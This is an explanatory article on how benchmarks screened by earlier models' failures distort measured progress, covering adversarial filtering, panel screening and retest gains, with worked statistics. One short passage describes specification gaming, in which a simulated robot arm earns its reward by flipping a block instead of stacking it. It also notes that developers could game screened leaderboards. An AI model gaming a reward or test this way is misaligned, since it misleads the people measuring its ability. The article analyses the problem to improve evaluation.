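# Benchmarks Built from Earlier Models' Failures: How They Distort Measured Progress and How They Age

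## What it means to test a model on another model's mistakes

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. AI researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress over time. Many benchmarks include only questions that some existing model answered wrongly, as Humanity's Last Exam does. That model is the screening model, and the resulting test is a screened benchmark. Screening makes a test harder, and it also makes every later score depend partly on which model did the screening.

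### Questions, keys and scores

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, give a typical item from ARC, their collection of school science questions. It asks which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it: luster, mass, weight or hardness. The answer key, which lists the answers the benchmark treats as correct, gives luster. A model's accuracy is the share of questions on which its answer matches the key. Random guessing among four options gives an accuracy of about 25%, which is called the chance level. A score of 25% is therefore no evidence of knowledge, and a score far below 25% is odd because random guessing would do better.

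A model's accuracy on a set of questions is an imperfect measure of its ability. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish the task, which is the skill researchers care about, from the benchmark, which is a specific dataset and metric used to measure it. They add that no general method can prove that a benchmark measures its task faithfully. The two can differ widely even when nobody has screened the questions. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings from two benchmarks presented as measures of reasoning often agreed no better with each other than with rankings from benchmarks for another capability, such as knowledge.

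Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores cluster well below that level, the paper calls it stagnation, which a better kind of model may later end.

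They measure this with an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index equals 1 when the models tie and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7 or more, meaning the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors. This count is rough because the formula treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. With other choices, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same band of the index, although their order barely changed.

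Saturation can be good news, because if the test was valid, many models scoring near the top means that they have mastered the task. It is a problem when models still differ in ways that matter but the test is too coarse to measure those differences.

### Why builders began to select failures

The time between a benchmark's release and models passing human performance on it shrank quickly. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* cites 15 years for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits; six years for ImageNet, an image collection; two years for SQuAD 1.1, which asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs; and one year for GLUE, a set of language tasks.

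A search for difficult tasks can easily become a selection of tasks that one model fails, as happened with SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE. Its organisers asked the research community for difficult tasks in 2019. Bowman and Dahl recount that the organisers had to leave out the large majority of submissions because the language model BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of human crowdworkers on them. Eight tasks on which BERT did poorly remained, and by 2021 models had effectively saturated all of them.

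Screening single questions applies the same idea more finely, and it makes a test better at distinguishing the best models for the same budget. Bowman and Dahl point out that a test of a few thousand questions can usually detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions. Easy questions therefore cost money while barely helping to tell the best models apart. Clark and colleagues screened questions for another reason. Simple search methods could answer much of any school science exam, and they feared that researchers would mistake progress on easy questions for progress on hard ones.

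Neither argument shows that a model's failures make a good test. Bowman and Dahl call such selection "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A builder can make a test harder or more precise in other ways, such as by designing better questions or adding many more. A set of failures can also leave out whole skills that the task requires, because the screening model had already learned them.

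### From altered questions to screened benchmarks

The idea of building tests against current systems is older than today's language models. Smith (2012), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, proposed a contest in which one player, "Zellig", corrupts real sentences and another, "Claude", must tell the real sentence from the corrupted one. (The name honours Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, not the AI model.) A Zellig is good only while it fools the best current Claudes, so its difficulty is temporary and relative to particular opponents. Smith also reported Dan Bikel's worry that researchers might chase the contest's score and lose sight of language itself.

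In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) took 1,000 SQuAD questions and added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question without answering it. The average score of sixteen published models, measured by overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36% when each model was given the sentence that hurt it most. A sentence picked at random, without using any model, still brought all sixteen down to 56% or lower, so the weakness was widely shared. In *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Potts asks whether such a failure reflects a flaw in the model or a training set that never gave it a fair chance to learn.

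Jia and Liang altered existing questions, but models can also be used to screen questions before they enter a benchmark. An early example is LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage from a novel. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, discarded every passage whose last word any of four language models found even slightly predictable, then paid people to check the rest. The practice spread to whole benchmarks in 2018. In March, Clark and colleagues split their 7,787 questions, placing the 2,590 that two simple programs had both failed in a Challenge Set. In August, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, released 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video, after an algorithm had replaced wrong answer choices that a group of simple classifiers could spot. People answered 88% correctly and the models of the time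 less than 60%. *HellaSwag* (2019), which used the same algorithm, states that this filtering makes the dataset hard however it is divided into training and test questions, whereas Jia and Liang's 2017 approach produced only a special test set.

### When the rule and the aim come apart

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated measure of success without achieving the intended goal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, illustrate it with a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which had done what it was rewarded for.

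Suppose a benchmark builder screens a pool of 1,000 four-option questions to find those that need reasoning in several steps. The builder gives the pool to a model M, which answers 700 correctly, and keeps the other 300. Some years later, a developer tests a new model, N, on those 300. The builder wanted questions that need reasoning but selected questions that M got wrong, and the two groups only partly overlap. M may have missed a question because it could not reason, lacked a fact, guessed wrong, or gave a right answer that the key marks as wrong. M may also have answered a hard question correctly by luck, so the screen removed a question that the builder wanted to keep.

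Clark and colleagues admit that their rule for ARC "only approximates" the goal of finding hard questions. In its defence they cite the low scores of other systems. On the test portion of the Challenge Set, the two screening programs scored 1% and 2%, far below chance, as the rule guarantees. Seven other systems scored between 20% and 27%, about what guessing would give. This is weaker support than it looks, because nearly all of those systems began with a text search much like the one used in screening, so they tended to fail on the same questions. One of the seven was the search-based screening program run on a different collection of text, and that change alone raised its score from 1% to 20%.

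The builder's rule can select the wrong questions before any later model exists, without anyone exploiting it. The 300 questions meet the condition "M fails", just as the flipped block met the condition on height, but the builder may not notice that some of them have little to do with reasoning.

A later model can also score well without being better at the task. The test omits the 700 questions that M answered correctly, so it can't reveal new errors on them. Bowman and Dahl observe that a model can therefore top such a leaderboard by making different errors rather than fewer, and they suggest that a developer could do this on purpose by avoiding the text on which M was trained. A later model may also exploit patterns in the questions that remain. The classifiers behind SWAG screened for stylistic giveaways, such as an ending's length or choice of words, but a stronger model may find patterns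 they missed and pick the right ending without following the scene.

Finally, a developer can train towards the known failures. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, present a platform on which people write examples to fool a current model, and they intend the examples both for testing models and for training stronger ones. Such training serves the benchmark's purpose if N learns to reason better, but it is gaming if N learns only to handle the kind of question people write to fool M. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which new benchmarks depend on the failures of earlier systems and new systems depend on those benchmarks, so the benchmarks and the systems they test are no longer independent.

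Suppose N answers 120 of the 300 questions correctly, so it scores 40% and M scores zero. This apparent large advance doesn't show that N is more accurate on the full pool, because nobody has tested N on the 700 discarded questions. Its accuracy on the full pool could be anywhere from 12% to 82%, compared with 70% for M. If N would get 580 of the 700 right, the two models are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl note that any imperfect model could face an unreasonable test made up entirely of its own errors. If the builder in this last case had screened the pool with N instead, N would score zero and M would score 40%.

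The example raises two questions about every screened benchmark. The first is whether a higher score by N shows more ability or only a greater difference from M. The second is whether the 300 questions stay useful once M is no longer in use and the models being tested were built after the screening.

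## How earlier models decide which questions are kept

In the example above, model M answered a finished pool of questions once, and the builder kept the ones it got wrong. Few benchmarks are built this simply. Some builders bring the model in while people are still writing the questions, and some use dozens of small classifiers instead of one large model. The method affects later scores because it determines what the surviving questions have in common. They may be questions that one model missed on one try, that half a panel of models missed, or whose answers no simple pattern gave away.

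### Writing until the model fails

In adversarial collection, people write new questions while a model answers them, and the builder keeps the questions the model gets wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Adversarial NLI* to build a test of natural language inference. The task is to decide whether a passage makes a second statement, the hypothesis, true (entailment) or false (contradiction), or leaves it open (neutral).

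A paid crowdworker received a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would mislabel. After each try, the worker saw the model's probability for each label. If the model chose the wrong label, the worker wrote down a guess at the reason and the task ended. If it chose the right one, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. The probabilities guided these attempts, since a worker who saw the probability of the right label drop from 90% to 60% after a change knew to try more changes of that kind.

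One passage defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The writer's statement that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat contradicts the passage, but the model answered "entailment". Two other people then checked the writer's label, and the question stayed if both agreed with it. If they disagreed with each other, a third broke the tie. Nie and colleagues discarded the question if the verifiers still did not back the writer. The melee question needed a third verifier because one of the first two had called it neutral.

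This check removed around two fifths of the model's apparent failures in the first round and about half in the later rounds. In the first round, the model's label differed from the writer's on 29.7% of all examples, but verifiers confirmed the writer's label on only 18.3%. In each of the two later rounds, the figures were about 17% and 8%. Writers earned a bonus only when other people confirmed their label, so they had a reason to avoid hypotheses that were merely confusing.

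The screening model changed from round to round:

- In round 1 it was BERT-Large, trained on two existing collections of inference questions, SNLI and MNLI. The passages came from Wikipedia.
- In round 2 it was RoBERTa, a stronger model, trained on the same collections plus a fact-checking dataset and the questions from round 1. Nie and colleagues trained several copies from different random starting points, and the system picked one at random for each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.
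- In round 3 it was again a group of RoBERTa copies, now also trained on the questions from round 2. The passages came from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia.

The average number of tries rose from 3.4 in round 1 to 6.4 in rounds 2 and 3, which Nie and colleagues read as a sign that the rounds grew harder. Raising the limit from five tries to ten would have raised the average by itself, but it cannot explain why the median also rose, from two tries to four, since half the round 1 jobs had already ended within two tries.

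The three test sets hold 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 questions, with the three labels equally common. Every question is a confirmed failure by the model that screened it. Some questions come from writers whose work never entered the training data, so a model can't do well on them just by learning particular writers' habits. The training set also includes examples that the screening model labelled correctly. The BERT-Large model used in round 1 scores zero on the round 1 test because it had to fail every question there. The RoBERTa copies used in later rounds may score above zero on their tests, because only the copy answering at the time had to fail.

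### Filtering a finished pool

In adversarial filtering, an algorithm goes through an existing set of questions and removes those that a model answers easily. Nobody writes new ones to replace them. The best-known such algorithm is AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering"), which *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced to clean up a large set of common-sense questions.

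Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank and two options for filling it. In one, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, and the model has to choose which of them had less time to get ready for school. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 such questions. Three other workers checked each one, and about 53,000 passed. The check screened out questions that were ambiguous or that a single word association gave away, but it could not catch patterns that only show up across thousands of questions. In one discarded question, a monkey loved some balls and ignored some blocks, and the model had to choose which he found exciting. The positive word "exciting" goes with the thing the monkey loved, so a model can answer many similar questions by matching positive words with positive words, without any common sense.

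AFLite looks for such patterns without anyone having to name them. For WinoGrande it worked as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa briefly on 6,000 of the questions and set those aside for good. Use the trained model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 or so into a representation, which is a fixed list of numbers.
2. Draw 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier on their representations. Such a classifier can only weight the numbers and add them up. Let it answer every question outside the draw, and repeat with new draws until there are 64 classifiers.
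3. Give each question a predictability score: the share of correct answers among the classifiers that did not train on it.
4. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with the questions that are left. Stop when fewer than 500 questions reach the threshold, or when fewer than 10,000 remain.

The procedure left 12,282 questions, of which 1,767 became the test set. As the pool shrinks, each removal is based on less evidence. With 47,000 questions in the pool, a question falls outside about four fifths of the draws, so its score is based on roughly 50 answers. Near the end, when the pool is little larger than a single draw, the score is based on about 12.

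AFLite removes questions whose answers are predictable from simple patterns in RoBERTa's representations, a narrower set than the questions RoBERTa can answer. RoBERTa supplies these representations but never answers the questions during the screening, and a question stays in even if 70% of the classifiers answered it correctly. A question that survives is therefore not necessarily one that a model got wrong.

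Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, later set out what the algorithm is trying to minimise. Let S be a set of questions, and let p(i) be the probability that a classifier trained on a random part of S, without question i, predicts the answer to i. The bias of the set is the average of these probabilities:

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ p(i), summed over all i in S.

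The ideal filter would find the subset with the lowest R among all those of at least a minimum size. There are too many subsets to try, so AFLite repeatedly removes the most predictable questions and recalculates how predictable the rest are. Recalculating matters because each removal changes the data the next classifiers train on. Le Bras and colleagues tested this on SNLI by removing the same number of questions in a single pass with a single model. RoBERTa then scored 72.1% on the remaining questions, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

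The researchers also tested the filter on artificial data in which they had planted the shortcuts. They generated points in two classes arranged as concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and gave three quarters of the points extra features that revealed the class. In one version, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 74.3% before filtering to 52.4% afterwards, close to the chance level of 50%. The accuracy of a classifier that could draw curved boundaries fell only from 89.9% to 82.5%. The filter had removed most of the shortcut and left a task that a suitable model could still do.

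With real questions, it's harder to tell which ones contain shortcuts and which are simply easy. On SNLI, the filter cut 550,000 training questions to 92,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. When trained on a random 92,000 questions, RoBERTa lost only about four points, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop. But people's accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may remove genuinely easy questions along with the biased ones.

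AFLite in this form filters training and test questions together. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) adapts it to a separate evaluation set. The classifiers train only on the training questions but also score the evaluation questions, and the algorithm records which ones it removes.

The older variant, used to build SWAG and HellaSwag, replaces wrong options with new ones from a text generator instead of removing questions. After each round of replacements, it retrains the model that spots wrong options.

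### Counting the votes of a panel

A panel filter drops any question that at least a set number of models in a panel answer correctly. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, was built by removing questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Among other criteria, BigCodeBench-Hard, a selection of difficult programming tasks, requires that fewer than half of a panel of models solved the task. A question that exactly half the panel answers correctly would pass the MMLU-Pro filter but not the BigCodeBench-Hard one.

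Using a panel of models makes the outcome depend less on one model's gaps, and it grades the questions as well as sorting them. *ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) shows both effects. It tests whether models can recognise the same building in different kinds of image, for example by choosing the photograph that matches a floor plan. A program generated 2,200 four-option questions, 200 for each of 11 question types. For the wrong options, the program chose the images that an image-recognition model rated most similar to the right one, so another model had already influenced the questions' difficulty at this stage.

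Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1 then answered all 2,200 questions. Parikh and García del Castillo y López kept the 1,013 questions that at most two of the four models answered correctly. Two researchers reviewed each of these. They could try the question first, and they knew how many models had answered it correctly, but not which models or what answers the models had chosen. They rejected questions with duplicate images, images of the wrong type or no answer that a person could work out. The final benchmark has 354 questions.

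| Screening models that answered correctly | Questions before review | Questions in ARCH-B | Share kept | Average accuracy of other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 147 | 33 | 22% | 28.7% |
| 1 of 4 | 256 | 77 | 30% | 41.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 610 | 244 | 40% | 59.0% |

The questions that all four models got wrong were the least likely to be kept after review. This may be partly because the final selection also balanced the question types. But it fits the warning from Parikh and García del Castillo y López that a question every model misses may be ambiguous or invalid as well as difficult.

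The last column covers models that took no part in the screening. Their accuracy rises with the number of screening models that succeeded, which shows that much of the difficulty is shared. Parikh and García del Castillo y López conclude that the difficulty does not reflect weaknesses of particular models, but the trend can't rule out that some of it does, because a question may be hard for every model and harder still for the four that screened it.

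The votes were also less stable than they appear in the table. During screening, the four models gave 565 correct answers to the 354 final questions (one each on 77 questions and two each on 244). In the published evaluation, just three of the four gave 645: GPT-4.1 answered 276 correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 253 and Pixtral Large 116. Random variation between runs or a change in settings could explain the difference. Either way, the same models could answer many of the questions that had counted as failures during screening.

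### Screening at submission

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) screened questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* on the submission page. They invited specialists to write very difficult questions in any academic subject, and nearly 1,000 contributed. A $500,000 prize fund rewarded the best submissions. About three quarters of the final questions require a short answer that must match the key, and the rest are multiple-choice with at least five options.

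Before a contributor could submit a question, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had to attempt it. If the question was text only, o1-mini and o1-preview had to attempt it too. GPT-4o then judged every response, including its own, against the contributor's answer.

A short-answer question was kept only if every model answered it wrong. For multiple choice, the paper gives two versions of the rule. According to its appendix, all the models but one had to answer wrong, to allow for a lucky guess. According to the main text, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. A question can pass the appendix's rule but fail the main text's. If one of four models correctly answers a five-option question with an image, the models' average is 25%, which is higher than the 20% expected from random guessing.

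Allowing one correct answer, in case a model guesses luckily, keeps many more hard questions. Suppose six models don't know the answer to a question and guess independently among five options. The probability that all six are wrong is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The probability that at most one is right is 0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or about 66%. A rule that allowed no correct answers would therefore discard about three quarters of such questions, and the rule that allows one still discards about a third.

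Contributors could also revise a question after seeing the models' responses. The guidelines encouraged this when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and suggested changes such as altering the number of options. The process resembles the loop in Adversarial NLI, except that the writers were specialists and faced several models at once. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models answered incorrectly and that went on to human review. Because contributors could revise a question and try again, the models' failure rate on first attempts cannot be calculated from these two numbers.

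Phan and colleagues did not treat a model's failure as proof of a question's quality. Their review instructions point out that a question can stump models "without testing advanced knowledge". Reviewers with graduate degrees scored each question and suggested improvements, then the organisers and a smaller group of trained reviewers chose which to accept. Reviewers also had to confirm that the models had really failed, because the automatic comparison sometimes marked a correct answer as wrong, but they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The review was therefore better at judging whether a question was suitable than whether its answer was right. After publication, the organisers offered rewards for reports of errors and hired students to solve a sample of the questions in full.

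The public benchmark has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep others in a private set. After the release, the organisers used models in one more round of selection. If a model answered a question correctly only with web search, a person checked the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find online.

### Selecting groups of tasks

AI agents now get tasks that take many steps and earn partial credit, so a screen based on right and wrong answers suits these tasks poorly. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) screened with scores instead. The benchmark places a model in a simulated company, called a world, with its own accounts, spreadsheets and other files, and gives it bookkeeping work such as finding out why two records disagree. Accountants wrote the tasks and the marking criteria, about 14 per task on average.

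The accountants produced 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored too high on them for the results to distinguish the models. Benchek and colleagues first removed 24 tasks with missing information, where the right response was to refuse or ask a question. For each world with at least 16 approved tasks, they then averaged the scores of three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) on the 16 hardest tasks. A score is the share of criteria that a model meets, averaged over three runs. The ten worlds with the lowest averages became the 160-task benchmark, and the next lowest became a public practice set.

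A task could be kept without any of the three models failing it, because selection depended on the average difficulty of the tasks in its world. A very hard task could also be dropped if its world was easy on average. Averaging three runs also makes the selection less sensitive to one unlucky answer than a single vote would be.

Expert reviewers checked the tasks before this selection. Afterwards, independent accountants solved 20 tasks from scratch, and their answers differed from the official solution on one.

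Benchek and colleagues warn that the selection may depress the scores of the three screening models and of others from the same developers. They doubt that it determined the ranking, because Claude Fable 5, the successor to Claude Opus 4.8, came first with 56.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5, came third. This is reasonable evidence that the selection did not severely lower the scores of a whole model line, but it doesn't show how many points the screening models themselves lost. Claude Opus 4.8 came fourth with 48.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro came eighth of nine with 32.4%, and the ranking alone doesn't show whether they placed lower because of the selection or because they were less capable.

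Depending on the procedure, an "attempt" is a new wording by a writer, an answer by a small classifier or a complete run by an agent.

| Procedure | Screening models | Attempts per question | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 1 (BERT-Large) | Up to 5 wordings | Two verifiers, and a third if they disagree |
| Adversarial NLI, rounds 2 and 3 | Several copies of RoBERTa, one picked at random each turn | Up to 10 wordings | Same as round 1 |
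| AFLite, as used for WinoGrande | 64 linear classifiers per pass, using RoBERTa's representations | About 50 answers in the first pass, about 12 near the end | Three workers, before filtering |
| ARCH-B | 4 | One vote per model | Two researchers, after screening |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 with an image, 6 for text only | No fixed number given; contributors could revise | Two rounds of expert review, after screening |
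| APEX-Accounting | 3 | Three runs per model | Expert review before screening; 20 tasks solved again afterwards |

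## Score gains that appear without any improvement

The number of attempts matters because a language model can give different answers to the same question. It usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones. A model that failed a question during screening may therefore get it right the next time even though the model has not changed, and the resulting rise in score is the retest gain.

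### From one failure to a formula

Let p be the chance that the screening model answers a particular question correctly on any one attempt, and suppose that attempts are independent. The builder keeps the question if the model fails it, which happens with probability 1 − p. The chance that the model fails and then succeeds on a retest is p(1 − p). If E[ ] stands for the average over the whole pool, the expected retest score is

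E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p].

If the builder keeps a question only after k failures in a row, it survives with probability (1 − p)^k, and the expected retest score becomes

E[p(1 − p)^k] / E[(1 − p)^k].

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions, a model almost always answers 700 correctly, has an even chance on each of another 200, and always misses the remaining 100.

| Questions in the pool | p | Left after one failure | Correct on retest | Left after four failures | Correct on retest |
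|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.95 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total: 1,000 | | 235 | 83 (35%) | 112.5 | 6.25 (5.6%) |

If the builder gives the model one attempt at each question and keeps only the ones it fails, about 235 questions remain, and the model's initial score on them is necessarily 0%. When the same model takes the finished test, it scores about 35%. More than half of the test's questions are ones it answers correctly at least half the time. Screening with four attempts leaves about 112 questions and lowers the retest score to about 5.6%.

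Statisticians call the general effect regression to the mean. Cases selected for an extreme result that was partly due to luck tend to be less extreme when measured again. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a student with a lucky midterm scores lower on the final exam without having cheated on either.

After one failure, the expected retest score simplifies to μ(1 − ρ), where μ is the model's accuracy on the full pool and ρ is the correlation between its results on two runs through the same questions. This follows because E[p(1 − p)] equals μ(1 − μ) minus the variance of p, and ρ equals that variance divided by μ(1 − μ). The expected score stays at zero if the model's results are identical on both runs (ρ = 1) and returns to μ if every question is equally hard for it (ρ = 0). In the example, μ is 76.5% and ρ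 is about 0.54, which again gives 35%.

### How much answers vary in practice

The size of the retest gain depends on how many questions a model gets right on some runs and wrong on others. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) ten times on each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Llama 3 failed 906 questions every time and passed 524 every time, so its results varied on the remaining 570 (29%). Qwen 2.5's results varied on 284 (14%).

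Cacioli also reports the correlation between single runs, which was 0.78 for Llama 3 (37.0% accuracy) and 0.89 for Qwen 2.5 (44.9% accuracy). Under the formula, these figures imply that after one screening attempt Llama 3 would score about 8% on its own failures and Qwen 2.5 about 5%. These scores are much lower than in the invented example, but still high enough to look like a small advance.

A model's answers to the same question can vary far more on other material. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) drew 30 questions from each of several benchmarks and put each question ten times to three commercial models. It counted the questions that at least one model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. It found 2 in MMLU-Pro, 8 in the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond and 21 in the hard part of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Thirty questions is a small sample,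 but the difference is large enough to suggest that a single failure is least informative about a model on difficult mathematics.

Cacioli's data also show how selection can flatter a successor. Llama 3.1 was only 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 on the full 2,000 questions. Cacioli then looked at the questions where a change was detectable:

- Llama 3 had answered 454 of these correctly no more than about a fifth of the time. Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 163 of them and reliably worse on none.
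- Llama 3 had answered 187 correctly at least about four fifths of the time. Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 of them and reliably better on none.

A benchmark screened with Llama 3 would keep most of the questions in the low-scoring group and discard most in the high-scoring group, so it would register the gains and miss the losses. Cacioli attributes part of the pattern to regression, since a result near the floor can only go up, but chance does not explain all of it. Llama 3.1 really did improve on some questions and get worse on others. Randomly swapping the two versions' labels rarely produced more than 229 reliable improvements, whereas the real comparison had 321.

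### Reading a score near zero

When companies release a model, they often publish a chart comparing its scores with those of older models. If one of the older models was used to screen the questions, it scores near zero because of the screening rule. In the example with one attempt, a chart could show 0% for the old model and 35% for an identical model presented as new. With four attempts, the identical model would still appear to gain 5.6 points.

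Phan and colleagues give a similar warning about their own benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. The models used to screen its questions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, still scored 2.7%, 4.1%, 4.6% and 8.0% on the finished test. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to noise, since a model may guess a question right on one run and wrong on another. They chose to keep such questions rather than filter harder. They add that the models' true floor is unknown and that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress".

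GPT-4o's score of 2.7% amounts to about 68 of the 2,500 questions. Some of these may not be retest gains, because the rule for multiple-choice questions allowed some correct answers, contributors revised questions after the screening, and a different model, o3-mini, judged the final answers. The 2.7% is therefore only a rough indication of how far a score can rise without any progress.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, repeats the caution and adds error margins, such as ±0.6 points for GPT-4o and ±1.1 for o1. These match the usual 95% margin for a test of 2,500 questions, which accounts for chance in sampling questions but not for the effect of choosing them because certain models failed. A successor to GPT-4o that scored 5% would be well outside GPT-4o's margin but might still be no more accurate overall,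 because it could fail on different questions. The caution is about small changes in score, and GPT-5's later 25.3% was a much larger change.

### MathArena Apex

MathArena, a platform run mainly by researchers at ETH Zurich, tests models on mathematics. It treated variation between runs as normal from the start: *MathArena* (2025) reports how often each model solved a problem in four attempts. In August 2025 the team used the same number of attempts to build Apex, a set of very hard competition problems. (It has no connection with APEX-Accounting.)

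To build Apex, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026) searched 2025 competitions for problems that leading models seemed unlikely to solve, and turned some proof problems into questions with a single final answer. Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 then each attempted every candidate four times. Apex contains the 12 problems on which all sixteen attempts failed. The Apex Shortlist contains another 48 on which at least one attempt failed. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the leading models of the time solved about half of the Shortlist.

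Sixteen failures, from four attempts by each of four models, are much stronger evidence than one. If each model had a one-in-five chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the problem would survive the screen less than 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶). But if the chance were one in twenty, it would survive 44% of the time, so the screen can't distinguish problems the models would rarely solve from those they would never solve. For example, *STAR-PólyaMath* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a later model not used in the screening, solved the second Apex problem in one run out of eight. A model whose true chance is one in eight will fail four times in a row 59% of the time.

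Google DeepMind included Apex in its launch chart for Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Model | Connection with the screening | Apex score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Screening model | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | Successor to a screening model, GPT-5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Successor to a screening model, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% |

These percentages would match 1, 2, 3 and 45 correct answers out of 192, which would be 16 attempts at each of the 12 problems. If so, the three low scores differ by only one or two answers, which is too few to rank them.

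Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most informative comparison because no model from its developer was used in the screening. It also scored close to zero, so the problems were hard for models of that time in general, not just for the four used to screen them. GPT-5.1 gained almost nothing from being a new version of one of those four. Retest gain therefore can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's 23.4%, although with 12 problems this score is equivalent to solving fewer than three every time. The best models have since reached 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist, and Dekoninck and colleagues have retired both.

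### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to require several failures before keeping a question. The builder only has to repeat the questions that the model has failed so far, so allowing up to four attempts per question in the pool of 1,000 takes about 1,510 answers rather than 4,000. Dekoninck and colleagues put the average cost of one of their current research problems at $1.07 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $11.49 for Gemini 4 Argon. Screening the pool would therefore cost about $1,600 with the cheaper model and $17,400 with the more expensive one, compared with $1,070 and $11,490 for a single attempt at each question. Each model added to the panel raises the cost further. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) tested models five times on each of its mathematics problems and used only five models, partly to keep the repeated attempts affordable.

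A larger drawback is the loss of questions. Four attempts leave 112 questions, compared with 235 after one attempt, so a builder who wants 235 would have to start with nearly 2,100. If specialists write the questions, the extra ones may cost far more than running the model.

Repeated attempts also change what the test contains. Questions that the model never answers correctly make up 43% of the set after one attempt and 89% after four. Some of these will be hard, but a question with a wrong answer key also stays in the set however many attempts the model makes, so more attempts call for more human checking. Dekoninck and colleagues cut a late draft of Apex from 24 problems to 12 after closer checking.

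Builders can also run the screening model again on the finished test and publish that score as the model's baseline. In the example, this takes only 235 more answers and replaces a meaningless 0% with 35%. This works only if the builder keeps the questions that the model now gets right, because deleting them would make the new run another round of screening and return the baseline to zero. The new run does not remove the own-vote penalty, which is the points a model loses because its own answers helped choose the questions.

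A fair comparison also requires giving the old and new models the same number of attempts per question. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, counts a question as solved if any of three attempts is correct. Under that rule, the unchanged model in the example would score 52% on its 235 failures instead of 35%. Comparing that score with a single-attempt baseline would add 17 points of apparent progress.

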